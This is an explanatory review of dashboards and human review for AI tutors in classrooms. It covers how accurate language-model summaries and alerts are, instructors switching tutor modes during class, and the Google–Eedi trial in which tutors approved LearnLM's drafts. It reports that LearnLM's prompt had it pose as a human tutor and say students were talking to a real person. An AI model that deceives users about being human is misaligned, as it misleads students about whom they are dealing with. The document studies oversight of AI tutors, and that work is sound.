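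A good check therefore has two people label a random sample of messages, excluding any used to write the prompt, without seeing the machine's labels. After they settle their disagreements, the check compares their labels with the machine's and reports agreement separately for each label. Instructors should be especially wary of labels for effort or motive. The human coders in *From Tool to Teammate* (2026) needed long discussions to separate genuine confusion from frustrated requests for the answer. This distinction matters because a dashboard may treat confusion as engagement and frustrated requests as a warning sign.

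### Grouping questions by topic

Instructors who tried MRDash asked for a list of the class's most frequent topics and mistakes, which it lacked. There are two common ways to produce one. The software can sort questions into topics that the instructor has approved in advance, or it can group similar questions and leave a person to name the groups.

*Detecting Knowledge Gaps from Conversational AI Interactions Using Curriculum Prerequisite Graphs* (Medhat, Park and colleagues, 2026) took the first approach for an online graduate course in AI. Its program assigned each question to one of 42 course topics or labelled it "unknown". On 70 questions that a teaching assistant had labelled, the program was right 80% of the time. That figure was raised by the 22 questions that belonged under "unknown", most of which the program recognised. On the other 48, which belonged to course topics, its accuracy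 was between 70% and 75%. In half of the errors, a keyword in the question led the program to the wrong topic. For example, it filed a question about a theory of primitive actions under "classification" when it belonged under "commonsense reasoning".

Medhat and colleagues also tested whether the topics with the most questions were the ones students rated hardest in a separate survey. The two rankings were only moderately correlated (0.49 across 28 topics). Half of the topics differed by no more than three places between the rankings, and five differed by more than ten. Students rated some late-semester topics as hard but seldom asked about them, while some introductory topics drew many simple questions about terms. An instructor who reteaches the topic with the most questions will often choose well, but may miss one that students have given up on.

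Dange and Lopez took the second approach. Their software grouped messages with similar meanings. At first, 234 of the 1,504 messages fitted no group, but human review and a second round of grouping reduced that to 18. The rest formed 47 groups, too many to take in at a glance, so the researchers merged them into five themes. One theme, "Energy, Fusion & Forces", was too broad to give an instructor much help in deciding what to reteach. It contained 974 messages, or about 65%, largely because words like "energy" turn up everywhere in physics.

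The names of the groups can also mislead. In the September chats, the sample message for a group called "Relativistic Energy Confusion" stated that an electron is moving at 0.7 times the speed of light. That looks like text from an exercise, which shows what the student was working on but not that she was confused. The largest September group, with 130 of 344 messages, was small talk such as "What's up fizzbot?". Dange and Lopez trained a program to predict which of the five themes a message belonged to, and it was right 90% of the time, compared with 65% for always guessing the largest theme. This shows that the themes are consistent, but the test cannot show that a theme corresponds to a real misunderstanding.

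### Writing the summary

MRDash's summary describes what the student was probably trying to do, where she had trouble and how the session went, an account an instructor couldn't get from a list of labels. But errors are harder to notice in prose, because a sentence can read fluently even when the chat doesn't support it.

LearnLens, a dashboard for middle-school science, summarises pupils' written answers to class questions rather than chats with a tutor, but the language model's task is similar. *LearnLens* (Srivastava, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o usually summarised the answers accurately but had more trouble identifying gaps in understanding. With an early prompt, it advised teachers to emphasise the water cycle more, which wasn't part of the unit on rainfall and runoff. The developers then added the curriculum's goals, the questions and some correct answers to the prompt.

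The later version could still draw doubtful conclusions. It reported that one pupil had described absorption as involving electrons, and listed confusion with chemical reactions or bonding as a possible explanation. Of the two teachers who saw this, one said the pupils didn't know about reactions or bonding yet, and the other called the feature very helpful. Both could be right, since the odd answer deserved attention even if the diagnosis was doubtful. The teachers said they trusted descriptions drawn from the pupils' answers but were wary of advice on what to teach next.

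*AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) reports a seven-week pilot of Colleague AI, a commercial classroom platform, with 21 teachers in Washington State in spring 2025. The teachers rated more than 140 summaries, each of a single actual tutoring chat, on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and usefulness. Half of the summaries were faultless on all five criteria. About 90% were fully clear, but only about two-thirds were fully accurate, so a fair number read well and still contained at least a minor error. Only four summaries got the lowest rating on more than one criterion. The teachers had access to the full chats, which makes their ratings better evidence than a general opinion of the tool, although four of the nine authors work for the company behind the platform.

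Pooling many chats did not remove the errors. Teachers rated 53% of the platform's class-level reports completely accurate and the other 47% partly accurate, yet they found 94% useful for planning. There were only 15 of these ratings, but they show that teachers can find a report useful even when it is only partly accurate.

The summary may also repeat the tutor's mistake. If the reflection AI also uses 1.96 as the multiplier for Lena's twelve commuting times, it could report that she has learned how to choose the multiplier. This is most likely when the same model tutors and writes the summary, since it may repeat its mistakes, as GPT-5.1 did on the physics questions. Giving the reflection AI the course notes may help, unless the notes caused the mistake.

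To check a summary properly, someone who knows the course should read the transcript before the summary, then mark each claim as supported or unsupported and note anything important that is missing. In daily use, the best safeguard is a link from each claim to the messages behind it, so that an instructor who reads "confused about degrees of freedom" can see in a few seconds what the student wrote. These links don't show what the summary left out, so someone still has to read a few whole transcripts now and then.

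### What four dashboards show

MRDash interprets the chats a good deal and shows none of the original text. SIMBA, which lets instructors build chatbots that question students step by step, is close to the opposite. Its dashboard, as Ferrettini, Nascimento and colleagues describe it in *SIMBA*, shows the number and length of messages, the time spent, how each student compares with the others, and the raw conversations. It writes no summaries, so it avoids summarization errors, but instructors can easily misread the counts. In a workshop, the developers asked instructors which student was most engaged with the chatbot. The student with the most messages could be one who pasted in thirty exercises one after another.

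*LLM-Driven Learning Analytics Dashboard for Teachers in EFL Writing Education* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard that combines summaries with the chats themselves. It is for teachers of university students who write essays in English as a foreign language with help from ChatGPT. Teachers see weekly chat counts, essay scores and tags for possible misuse, such as asking for a whole essay or paraphrasing too much. They can also see an essay's edit history next to the chat, so they can check whether a student who asked for a better opening then rewrote it herself. GPT-4 also sorts prompts by the learning objectives in the course book, but Kim and colleagues did not evaluate this step.

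| Dashboard | What it condenses | What the instructor sees | Original text? | Who tried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRDash | Chats with a programming tutor | Types of prompt, session summaries, risk signals | No | 6 instructors and 8 students, one workshop |
| English writing dashboard | Chats with ChatGPT and essay drafts | Chat counts, essay scores, misuse tags, edit history | Yes | 6 teachers, interviews |
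| SIMBA | Chats with instructor-designed bots | Message counts and lengths, time spent, comparisons between students | Yes | 8 instructors, one workshop |
| LearnLens | Pupils' written answers | Sample answers, word clouds, bar charts, class summary and misconceptions | Yes | 2 teachers, interview |

These were all small trials of whether instructors liked and understood the display, and none reports how often it was wrong. For the MRDash workshop, Ma and colleagues loaded the prototype with 230 real sessions from 22 students in a 2024 programming course, under pseudonyms. Participants explored it for about half an hour, then filled in a questionnaire with a five-point scale. Instructors rated it 4.5 for usefulness, 4.67 for saving time and 4.0 for trustworthiness. The students were also positive, and comfortable with high-level summaries as long as the details of their chats stayed private.

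The trust rating is weak evidence of accuracy because instructors didn't have the transcripts and could judge only whether the summaries sounded plausible. One instructor raised this problem and asked for a way to inspect the details, at least for students at risk. The rating for time saved is a forecast, since nobody had yet used MRDash to teach a class. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries and risk signals may be incomplete or inaccurate and could vary with the model, and they call for further validation.

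At the SIMBA workshop, five of the eight instructors proposed using the dashboard to follow students' understanding, and only one proposed using it to monitor the chatbot's answers. Instructors may need a reminder to check the chatbot as well.

### Raising alerts

Alerts flag sessions that the instructor should look at. MRDash's risk signals include a student asking for direct answers, failing to verify the AI's output or repeating a misconception, and each signal comes with a brief note. Ma and colleagues intend these signals as indicators, not verdicts. Other systems use simple rules. For example, *ClassAid* (2026), a tool for live programming classes, notifies the instructor when a student gives three "dislikes" within one task.

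Like students' own flags, a detector's alerts will be mostly false if the problem is rare, even if the detector is accurate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions need the instructor's attention, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. This means it flags 90% of the sessions that need attention and leaves alone 90% of those that don't.

| | Needs attention | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
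| Alert | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alert | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detector raises 116 alerts, and only 18 of them, about one in six, are real. If the instructor spends five minutes on each alert, she needs almost ten hours, more than eight of them for false alarms. Raising the sensitivity to 99% would barely change these numbers. Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the total to about 28 alerts, nearly two-thirds of them real. For something like copying, where a missed case does limited harm, a developer should work on the false alarms first. For signs of self-harm, the two sessions the detector missed matter more than the 98 false alarms.

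A student's chance of a false alarm also grows with each session. The students in the MRDash data had about ten sessions each. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of harmless sessions at random, a student with ten harmless sessions has a 65% chance of at least one false alert (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A dashboard that marks a student as at risk after a single flagged session would wrongly mark about two-thirds of such students. Ma and colleagues don't report the sensitivity or specificity of MRDash's signals, so readers can't do this calculation for the real system.

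In practice, the errors will affect some students more than others. Teachers in the Colleague AI pilot noticed that its reports tended to describe curious students who spent their chats testing the AI's abilities as less engaged and in need of academic support. Such a student might get a false alert nearly every week while her classmates get none. Teachers may also disagree about what deserves an alert. Kim and colleagues note that the same use of ChatGPT may seem helpful to one teacher and harmful to another, and conclude that teachers should be able to adjust how a dashboard detects misuse.

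An instructor can count the false alerts by opening each one, but it is much harder to find out how many sessions the detector misses. In the example, the two missed sessions are among 884 without an alert, and an instructor who read 100 of those at random would have a 79% chance of finding neither. Developers can get a better estimate by adding test chats with known problems, or by having people read a large set of sessions in full before running the detector on it.

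## How can an instructor watch and steer the tutor during a class?

During a class, an instructor can't read every chat or work through a long queue of alerts. In the classroom trial of *ClassAid*, 54 students worked on programming tasks for 50 minutes with an AI tutor available. They asked 547 questions and received 1,107 messages, about one every three seconds across the class. For each student, the instructor has a few seconds to decide whether to leave them alone, walk over, explain something to the whole class or change how the tutor behaves. Ma and colleagues concluded from their design discussions that this choice is hard even with the data on screen, because instructors may struggle to quickly tell productive use of AI from overreliance.

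### Tutti: the class and the single student

Some of the design work was for rule-based tutoring software. *A Dashboard to Support Teachers During Students' Self-paced AI-Supported Problem-Solving Practice* (Aleven, Blankestijn and colleagues, 2022) presents Tutti, a live dashboard designed with 20 middle school teachers. One screen gives an overview of the class, and another shows a single student's work in detail. *A teacher's perspective on developing a dashboard for intelligent tutoring systems* (Blankestijn, 2021) gives the teachers' reasons for what appears to be an earlier version of the dashboard.

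The overview addresses three needs that teachers named in earlier interviews: seeing what students are doing, quickly reaching those who need help, and correcting difficulties in time. A table lists each student's progress, working time and current status. A panel beside it shows notifications about students who are struggling, idle or misusing the software, for example by clicking through hints.

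Two of the eight teachers who discussed early sketches wanted notifications to appear on every screen, so that they could learn about one student while looking at another. Blankestijn kept notifications in the overview panel at first, concerned that they would appear too often and distract the teacher. Another teacher wanted each notification to explain what the student had got wrong. That was hard to build for many tutors with different formats, so the notifications showed the problem and the skill instead.

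Blankestijn offered the teachers three ways to look closely at a student's work: a live view of the screen, a step-by-step replay, and a "snapshot" of a whole problem with errors and hints marked on it. Six teachers thought replay would let them examine a problem most thoroughly. Five valued snapshots for showing patterns across problems. For example, a student who relied on hints in the first problem may have used them well if she later does the same step unaided. Three liked that students wouldn't have to explain what was wrong, which some children can't put into words.

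The classroom version has snapshots and replay but no live picture. One teacher had said there would be no time to check a live picture while walking around the room. Five of the eight teachers also objected to typing in the student's workspace because it would take away the student's autonomy.

The evidence for Tutti's design is about usability. Five teachers tried 18 tasks on the prototype, and Blankestijn judged that 11 of the tasks were highly clear to them. Aleven and colleagues later piloted part of the system in remote classrooms. Researchers have also run a classroom experiment on learning with a related tool, the Lumilo glasses, which show symbols above students' heads.

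Much of Tutti's closer view depends on rule-based software that marks each step right or wrong. Chats with an AI tutor aren't marked this way, so a dashboard for them has to show the raw text or have another language model judge it. Tutti helps the teacher choose which students to visit, while ClassAid also lets her change how the tutor responds.

### How ClassAid's tutor decides what to send

ClassAid's tutor runs on GPT-4o and works in six stages. Suppose a student, Omar, gets a blank bar chart because his code doesn't specify what the vertical axis should show. In the first stage, the software records his edits, test runs and questions, and counts him as inactive after 240 seconds without a key press or click. It also classifies each question using Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale of thinking that runs from remembering to creating.

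The second stage checks for a reason to act. A question or a failed run has the highest priority, followed by a long pause, then a pattern such as repeated errors. Limits on how often pauses can trigger a message reduce interruptions. In the third stage, the model reviews Omar's history, including his earlier errors and the concepts he seems to have mastered.

In the fourth stage, the model drafts three replies of each type that the instructor currently allows. In the fifth, it picks one. If the instructor has left the type open, the model first chooses between a hint and a direct fix, weighting Omar's level of thinking at 50%, his history at 30% and the type of error at 20%. It then ranks the drafts, mainly by relevance.

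The last stage decides whether to step in. The tutor responds at once to a request for help or a long pause. Otherwise it rates three factors from 0 to 1 and combines them:

score = 0.4 × errors + 0.3 × level of thinking + 0.3 × history

The tutor sends a message when the score is above 0.5. If Omar's errors rate 0.9 for how strongly they suggest he needs help, his level of thinking 0.4 and his history 0.2, the score is 0.54 and the tutor messages him. If his errors rate 0.7 and the other ratings stay the same, the score is 0.46 and the tutor leaves him to explore. The calculation is less exact than these figures suggest, because under the published prompt the language model works out the score itself. The weights came from interviews with instructors, and the trial did not compare them with other weights.

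### Four modes and three alerts

The instructor controls the tutor by choosing one of four modes.

| Mode | What the student gets | Omar's blank chart |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | Questions and hints | "What should the vertical axis show?" |
| Technical | An explanation and corrected code | Code that adds a count to the vertical axis |
| Automatic | Whichever of these two the model thinks suits the student | Either reply |
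| Silent | No replies | Nothing |

The modes copy what programming instructors told the researchers they do themselves, which is to start with open questions, become more direct when a student hits a specific obstacle, and hold back when a student relies on them too much. The instructor can set the mode for the whole class with one button or change it for a single student. The student's screen shows the current mode.

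On the dashboard, each student has a card with task scores and a colour for the mode. Clicking the card opens the full chat. One chart counts how often each student asks for answers or asks questions that show critical thinking, and another counts the most common code errors. There are three alerts:

- The tutor in automatic mode has given a student direct fixes three times in a row.
- A student has given three dislikes within one task.
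- A student has finished a task in under three minutes.

The dislike alert is the only one that depends on what students think of the tutor. It went off three times in the trial. Students gave 24 dislikes and 29 likes, so more than 95% of the messages got no rating. A dislike doesn't mean the reply was wrong, since a student who wants the answer may dislike a good hint. If Lena had asked for her multiplier in a supervised class, she would have set off none of these alerts, because she asked one question, thanked the tutor and took her time over the homework.

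### One lesson, eight class-wide changes

The trial took place in a 75-minute session of a graduate course on data visualisation. After a 20-minute tutorial, the students made two charts in Vega-Lite, a charting language that few of them had tried. The instructor and two teaching assistants ran the dashboard.

The team began with the whole class in heuristic mode. Ten minutes later nobody had finished a task, so they switched everyone to automatic mode. When half the class had completed the first chart, they moved the students who were still struggling into technical mode. They returned the whole class to heuristic mode for the second chart. An illustration in the paper gives a different order, with slow students moving to technical mode after 10 minutes and the whole class to automatic at 20, so the sequence is uncertain. The team made eight class-wide changes in all.

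They also opened the logs of 46 students, changed the mode for 22 of them individually and helped five in person. They dealt with 12 of the 15 alerts, so something else, such as repeated requests for answers or low scores, must have led them to open many of the logs.

In one of these interventions, the error chart showed the same mistake across the class, and the instructor immediately explained a concept she had left out. She also put a student who kept asking for answers into silent mode. When the student asked why, the two of them talked about the value of independent thinking. Another student, who couldn't finish even in technical mode, turned out never to have used an AI tool, so the instructor showed the student how to ask it questions.

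This took a lot of staff time. If the three of them had spent 50 minutes only reading logs, they would have had just over three minutes for each of the 46. An instructor working alone would have had about one minute for each, with no time left to walk around or explain anything.

### How good were the tutor's replies?

Two instructors who had taught data visualisation rated a random half of the students' questions. For each question, they judged one hint, one technical reply and the labels the software had given the question. They also rated a sample of automatic mode's choices.

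| What they judged | Sample | Mostly correct, by each rater | Mostly incorrect, by each rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints | 274 | 92%, 91% | 2%, 1% |
| Technical replies | 274 | 96%, 94% | 2%, 1% |
| Level of thinking (Bloom's taxonomy) | 274 | 93%, 91% | 3%, 3% |
| Critical thinking or answer-seeking | 274 | 94%, 92% | 2%, 3% |
| Automatic choice of hint or fix | 106 | 88%, 82% | 5%, 6% |

These are good results for GPT-4o on two simple tasks, and they don't carry over to newer models or harder subjects. If the same rates held for all 1,107 messages, about 18 would have been mostly wrong and about 55 more partly wrong, and none of the three alerts checks for such errors.

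*ClassAid* also reports about 95% agreement between raters for the replies, which measures how consistent the raters were, not how accurate the replies were. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.70 for the hints but only 0.39 for the technical replies. The raters agreed that most of the code help was good, but they agreed much less on which replies had faults.

Automatic mode's choices got the lowest ratings. The researchers point out that human instructors also disagree about whether a student needs a hint or a fix. In later interviews, one educator doubted that prompts alone could make automatic mode choose reliably. Another suggested turning it on only after the system had collected enough data about the students.

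### What the trial can't show without a comparison group

The trial shows that a teaching team could run the system in a real class, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show that students did better because of the system. The researchers explain that the session was too short to add another condition and that repeating the tasks would have tired the students and given them practice.

Students averaged 3.87 out of 5 on the first task and 3.97 on the second, and their average time fell from 21 minutes to 17. Both tasks used the same dataset and charting language, so practice could explain the improvement. The effect of the mode changes is equally hard to judge. The team switched to automatic mode because nobody had finished after 10 minutes, but the first task took 21 minutes on average, so students might have started finishing just as soon in heuristic mode.

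On a seven-point scale, students rated the accuracy of the feedback 5.33 and how much the instructor's mode changes had helped them learn 4.94. The second rating can't show that the changes worked, since no one took the same lesson without them. Only 15% of students preferred heuristic feedback, which made up about two-thirds of the messages they received. Students may have preferred direct fixes because these helped them finish, though not necessarily learn more.

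A better trial could keep the tutor in one mode for a random half of the class and let the instructor steer it for the rest, then test everyone a week later without the tutor. The trial would need several classes to separate the effect of steering from the skill of one instructor.

The researchers then interviewed eight university educators for 90 minutes each. The educators looked at three moments from the recorded lesson when the instructor had been changing modes often. For each moment, they chose modes themselves and then watched what she had done. They liked being able to control the tutor, and one said this reinforced the instructor's central role. Their criticisms were mostly about how long it takes to find information. One said details of a student's behaviour were scattered across several views. Another said the dashboard shows who keeps asking for answers, but the instructor has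 to search for their questions.

The interviews are weak evidence that the dashboard leads to good decisions. The educators came from the researchers' professional networks, two had helped at the design stage, and none was teaching a class while using the dashboard. The paper doesn't report how often they chose the same mode as the instructor, which would have shown whether experienced teachers interpret the same screen the same way.

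### Does ClassAid answer the instructors' worries?

Before building the system, the researchers interviewed seven university programming instructors. The instructors didn't fully trust AI output, which they thought could be wrong or biased, or could encourage overreliance. In large classes, they already couldn't follow everyone's progress or see which problems were widespread. Several also feared losing authority. One asked why students would still need instructors if AI gave them quick and accurate answers. Another said that students who had asked the AI stopped coming to them.

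ClassAid does the most to reduce the instructor's blind spots. The instructor could see at once who had started working, and she used the error chart to find a concept she had forgotten to explain. But she could still miss quiet students. When a student stops working, the tutor messages the student, but none of the three alerts notifies the instructor. Students in silent mode don't get that message either. The question chart also puts the students who ask the most at the top, so those who ask nothing are the easiest to overlook.

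These controls only partly address the worry about trust. The instructor can read any chat, but usually after the student has read the reply, and the modes control how much help the tutor gives rather than whether it is correct. If the tutor misstates a rule, switching from technical to heuristic mode may turn the mistake into a misleading hint, while switching to silent mode prevents further mistakes by stopping all help.

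The design gives instructors control over how the tutor helps. The student in silent mode faced a decision that a person had made and could explain. However, ClassAid may not bring students back to the instructor. Six of the ten students interviewed said they were more likely to turn to AI than to an instructor when they had difficulties, mainly because they felt shy or uncomfortable. Seven thought ClassAid struck a better balance than ordinary chatbots because it helped them while keeping their difficulties visible to the instructor.

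### Keeping control or splitting attention?

The best argument for live control is that the instructor knows things the software doesn't, such as how much time is left, what she forgot to explain and what comes next week. Holstein and Aleven (2021), in *Designing for human-AI complementarity in K-12 education*, note that tutoring software doesn't usually coordinate with teachers on the order and pace of the work, so its decisions can conflict with their plans. An instructor who can switch the tutor to hints when a new topic starts can resolve such a conflict during the lesson.

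An instructor can also set much of the tutor's behavior before class. Liu, Sun and colleagues studied 16 school teachers who wrote instructions for the AI before class on the Colleague AI platform (*Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*, 2026). In spring 2025, 878 students had 1,479 chats under these instructions. About 71% stayed fully on track, and fewer than 1% went substantially off track. Chats were 8.5 percentage points less likely to include a final answer when teachers had told the AI not to give direct answers.

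The prepared instructions worked less well for difficult thinking. In 38% of chats, students didn't reach the level of thinking the teacher had aimed for. The shortfall was smaller when the prompt set a clear end point. Teachers chose their own prompts, so other differences between their classes may explain part of these results. Two of the six researchers also work for the company behind the platform. Still, instructions written the day before don't take up the teacher's attention during class, so live control is most useful for what she couldn't predict, such as a class that gets stuck where she expected no trouble.

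The main argument against live control is that using the screen takes instructors' time away from students and affects which students get help. Two studies suggest that teachers divide their attention unevenly among students with or without a chatbot.

*Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* (Jin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14 maths classes with 339 students who used MATHia, a rule-based tutor. The teachers had a live dashboard, where they recorded which students they helped. Students who had been helped before got help in 6.8% of their class sessions, compared with 2.6% for those who hadn't. The link remained after the researchers accounted for idle time and class size. Idle students had much higher odds of getting help in the same session, but slightly lower odds in the next one. *Revealing Networks* (2023), which followed a single teacher, also found that disengagement prompted visits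 from the teacher.

In interviews for the same project, nine teachers said they tried to spread their attention fairly. The classroom results show that a live dashboard doesn't automatically spread help evenly, but they don't prove that teachers were unfair, because students who needed help once may have needed it again. The records also cover only visits that teachers logged, in about 4% of student sessions, and the researchers had picked classes whose teachers logged often. Jin and colleagues cite other classroom research in which dashboards made feedback more even across students of different ability, so the effect probably depends on what the dashboard shows and how the teacher uses it.

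Without a dashboard, the teacher may notice mainly the students who speak up. *When Scaffolding Breaks* (Myung, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes 157 eighth-graders in South Korea who used an AI writing helper in English lessons for six weeks. A researcher who watched three of the lessons saw a few extroverted students dominate the teacher's attention while many others asked the AI instead of speaking up. The AI also improved everyone's writing, which made it harder for the teacher to tell who was struggling. Some weaker students were having it write whole sentences for them.

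A dashboard that showed the chats could have helped this teacher see who was asking for whole sentences. One that displayed only finished work or task scores would have been less useful. Three observed lessons in one school are limited evidence, but they weaken the idea that an instructor who ignores the screen will see her students more fairly, since she may just miss different ones.

A single instructor with a large class should therefore probably write the tutor's rules beforehand, make a few changes for the whole class, and steer individual students' chats only after reading them. The dashboard should also show her which students she hasn't visited. Jin and colleagues suggest a list of students who have had little attention, a limit on repeated visits, and a quick check of the whole class at the start of each session. The list would need only a record of which students the instructor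 has already helped, without a language model or any judgement about who is struggling.

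## What happens when a person approves every message?

In the *ClassAid* trial, the instructor could open any chat, but the student had usually read the reply by then. With pre-send review, a student sees each message only after a person has approved it. Google and Eedi, a British company with an online maths platform, tried this in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes the trial, in which human tutors checked every message that Google's LearnLM model drafted.

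The 165 students were aged 13 to 15, and their classes already used Eedi for an hour a week. The 17 tutors were qualified teachers who chatted with students by text during lessons. Google and Eedi ran and analysed the trial themselves. It lasted only seven weeks, but they assigned the different kinds of help at random, so it gives better evidence on learning than a usability test.

### From a wrong answer to a chat

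Eedi's questions are multiple choice, with one right answer and three wrong ones, each corresponding to a common misconception. A student's choice therefore usually suggests what they have misunderstood before any chat begins. In one question, students find the value of 2r² − 4r when r = −2. A student who thinks that −4 × −2 is −8 would get 0 instead of 16.

The researchers used two rounds of random assignment to decide what help students got after a wrong answer. At the start of the trial, they assigned 91 students to get written hints about their misconception and 74 to get live chats. Then, each time one of those 74 students started a chat, the platform randomly chose whether the tutor would write the messages alone or supervise LearnLM. The student's screen looked the same in both cases. Because the same student could get both kinds of chat, a difference in results between the two kinds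 is unlikely to come from differences between students.

Google built this version of LearnLM by training Gemini 2.0 Flash further for teaching. For each chat, the prompt supplied the question, the correct answer, the student's answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. It instructed the model to guide the student with short questions and to pose as a human tutor. One of the stock replies to rude students said they were speaking to a real person. Students had learned during the consent process that tutors might use AI, and a human tutor did approve each message, but the reply would be false if no tutor were involved.

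Tutors could approve, edit or replace each draft. The researchers asked them to revise a message until they would be happy to send it as their own.

### What the tutors changed

Tutors sent 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unchanged and edited the other 25.6% before sending them, a share called the edit rate. If changes of one or two characters count as approvals, tutors approved 76.4%. Nearly all of these tiny edits removed or changed an emoji. The median edit altered 59 characters, roughly ten words.

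The researchers sorted the edits by their apparent purpose, and three purposes covered almost all of them.

| Reason for the edit | Share of edits | LearnLM's draft | What the tutor sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | Confirms the right answer, then asks the student to explain it | Confirms the right answer, then explains a step |
| Clarity | 33.6% | Asks what subtracting 0 from 20 tells the student | Asks how many students are in the class |
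| Tone | 19.5% | Opens with "Okay" | Opens with "Great" |

Pacing was a problem because LearnLM kept asking questions after students had understood. All five tutors the researchers interviewed mentioned this, and one said students got frustrated and lost interest. Craig Barton, Eedi's head of education, says in *AI in Education #7* that the longer edits tended to come at the end of a chat, when the tutor sent the student back to the lesson. Tutors also added personal touches. One liked to greet students she had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because its prompt held no record of earlier chats.

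An edit isn't always an improvement. In the pacing example, the tutor spared the student another question but lost a chance to find out whether she had guessed. Comparing heavily edited chats with lightly edited ones wouldn't show whether the edits helped, because tutors probably intervene more when a chat is going badly.

The researchers found five factual errors and no harmful content in the edited drafts. In one, a student had said that an event with a probability of 0.9 was impossible, and LearnLM replied as if the student had called it certain. In another, LearnLM asked a student, "So you're saying the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2?" The tutor changed the 2 to a 3. The size of an edit is a poor guide to how serious the problem was, and this draft counts as approved in the 76.4% figure because only one character changed.

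The other three errors were a stray Chinese word for "triangle", a reference to three numbers where there were two, and a muddled account of the chance of snow. LearnLM mostly got details of the conversation wrong rather than the maths, probably in part because its prompt included the correct answer. The error count also depends on how the coders classified edits. They counted about 310 as improving "factual or contextual clarity" but only five as fixing factual errors.

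### Did the students learn more?

The researchers measured learning with the questions students answered next on the platform. They adjusted the results for how well each student had done in the ten weeks before the trial.

| Measure of success | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the same unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
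| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The second attempt is a weak test of learning because it comes right after a chat about the same question. A student who rules out her first answer and guesses among the rest would be right a third of the time. The next topic is a better test because students face a new kind of problem without help. Students who had needed no help on the previous topic got 69.0% of these problems right, only slightly more than students LearnLM had tutored.

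Supervised LearnLM beat the human tutors by 5.5 percentage points on the next topic, a promising but not firm result based on 328 supervised chats and 376 human ones. Under the researchers' statistical model, there is a 95% chance that the true gap lies between −1.4 and +12.4 points (the 95% credible interval), so the supervised chats may have been much better or slightly worse. The researchers put the probability that they were better at 93.6%.

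The gap is a little less certain because the comparison included a chat only if the student started the next topic on the same day. According to the trial's figures, this happened after 70% of supervised chats and 75% of human ones. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, said in The 74's *AI tutors, with a little human help, offer ‘reliable’ instruction, study finds* that students had longer conversations in supervised chats. Some slower students may have run out of lesson time after a long chat and been left out of the comparison, which would make LearnLM look better. A five-point difference could also be due to chance.

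The advantage over hints is larger, at 10.1 points (interval 4.6 to 15.4). However, students who cancelled a chat before the tutor's first message got a hint instead, and the researchers counted them in the hint group. If less patient students cancelled more often, hints would look worse than they are.

If the gap between LearnLM and the human tutors is real, it could have several causes. According to Barton, Groot suspects that the human tutors diagnosed the misconception and fixed it quickly, while LearnLM made students think about their own reasoning. The longer conversations may themselves have helped. Groot also told The 74 that the key was detailed information about what each student had studied over the previous 20 weeks. The published prompt contains no such history, although it includes a predicted quiz score that may draw on it.

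The comparison also gave LearnLM an advantage. A reader commenting on No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* pointed out that an experienced teacher reviewed LearnLM's drafts, while no one checked the human tutors' own messages. But the comparison could have worked against LearnLM too, because three of the five interviewed tutors said they had learned from its questions. If they used the same questions when working alone, the gap would shrink.

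### No one used LearnLM without supervision

A tutor checked LearnLM's messages to every student who chatted with it. The trial compared tutors who had LearnLM's help with tutors who didn't, so it roughly measures the effect of giving a tutor the AI. Measuring the effect of the tutor's checks would have required a group that used LearnLM alone.

Without that group, two opposite conclusions fit the results. The edits may have been mostly cosmetic, in which case LearnLM alone would have taught just as well for a tiny fraction of the cost. Or the tutors may have stepped in when students would otherwise have given up.

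The tutors' approval rate understates how many students they affected. They approved three-quarters of the drafts, which seems to favour the first conclusion, but a typical supervised chat had about eight turns. If LearnLM drafted four of them and the edits fell at random, about 70% of chats would have contained at least one edit. If it drafted all eight, about 90% would have. Edits probably cluster in difficult chats, so the true share may be lower, but many students got a conversation that LearnLM wouldn't have produced alone. An edit can also change what follows, because the model bases its next draft on the conversation so far.

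Google and Eedi's second trial has the same gap. Its registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), lists four groups: written and video help, a human tutor alone, and two versions of a human-supervised AI tutor. One version gets only the current question and misconception, and the other also gets the student's history. Eedi's *Launched* confirms that a person reviews every AI message and says the trial covers 1,525 students in ten schools. Eedi expected results by September 2026.

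The second trial also improves on the first by keeping each student in one group for the whole period and using STAR Maths, an independent standardised test, as its main outcome. It could therefore show whether gains build up and last. But the researchers designed it mainly to compare the two AI versions. Even for that comparison, they expected only a 59% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations (a tenth of the typical spread in students' scores).

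A trial could include a group that receives the AI's messages without a tutor's approval and still protect those students. Tutors could watch each message as it goes out, record the edits they would have made, and step in only if a student seemed to be at risk. This would show whether the edits improve learning and which kinds are worth a tutor's time.

### Errors the tutors may have approved

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes an audit of all 3,617 drafts and gives the error rate as 0.1%. The methods section and the appendix on edits show that the search for errors was narrower. The researchers only counted approvals for the 2,691 unchanged drafts. They coded the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, and found the five errors there. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed labels for each edit, two of the researchers refined the categories, and two expert tutors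 checked the result.

An error that a human tutor approved would therefore not appear in the count. Suppose Lena's AI statistics tutor had worked under the same system and drafted a message with the multiplier 1.96, and a busy reviewer had clicked "approve". The message would have counted as one of LearnLM's successes, and nobody would have looked at it again.

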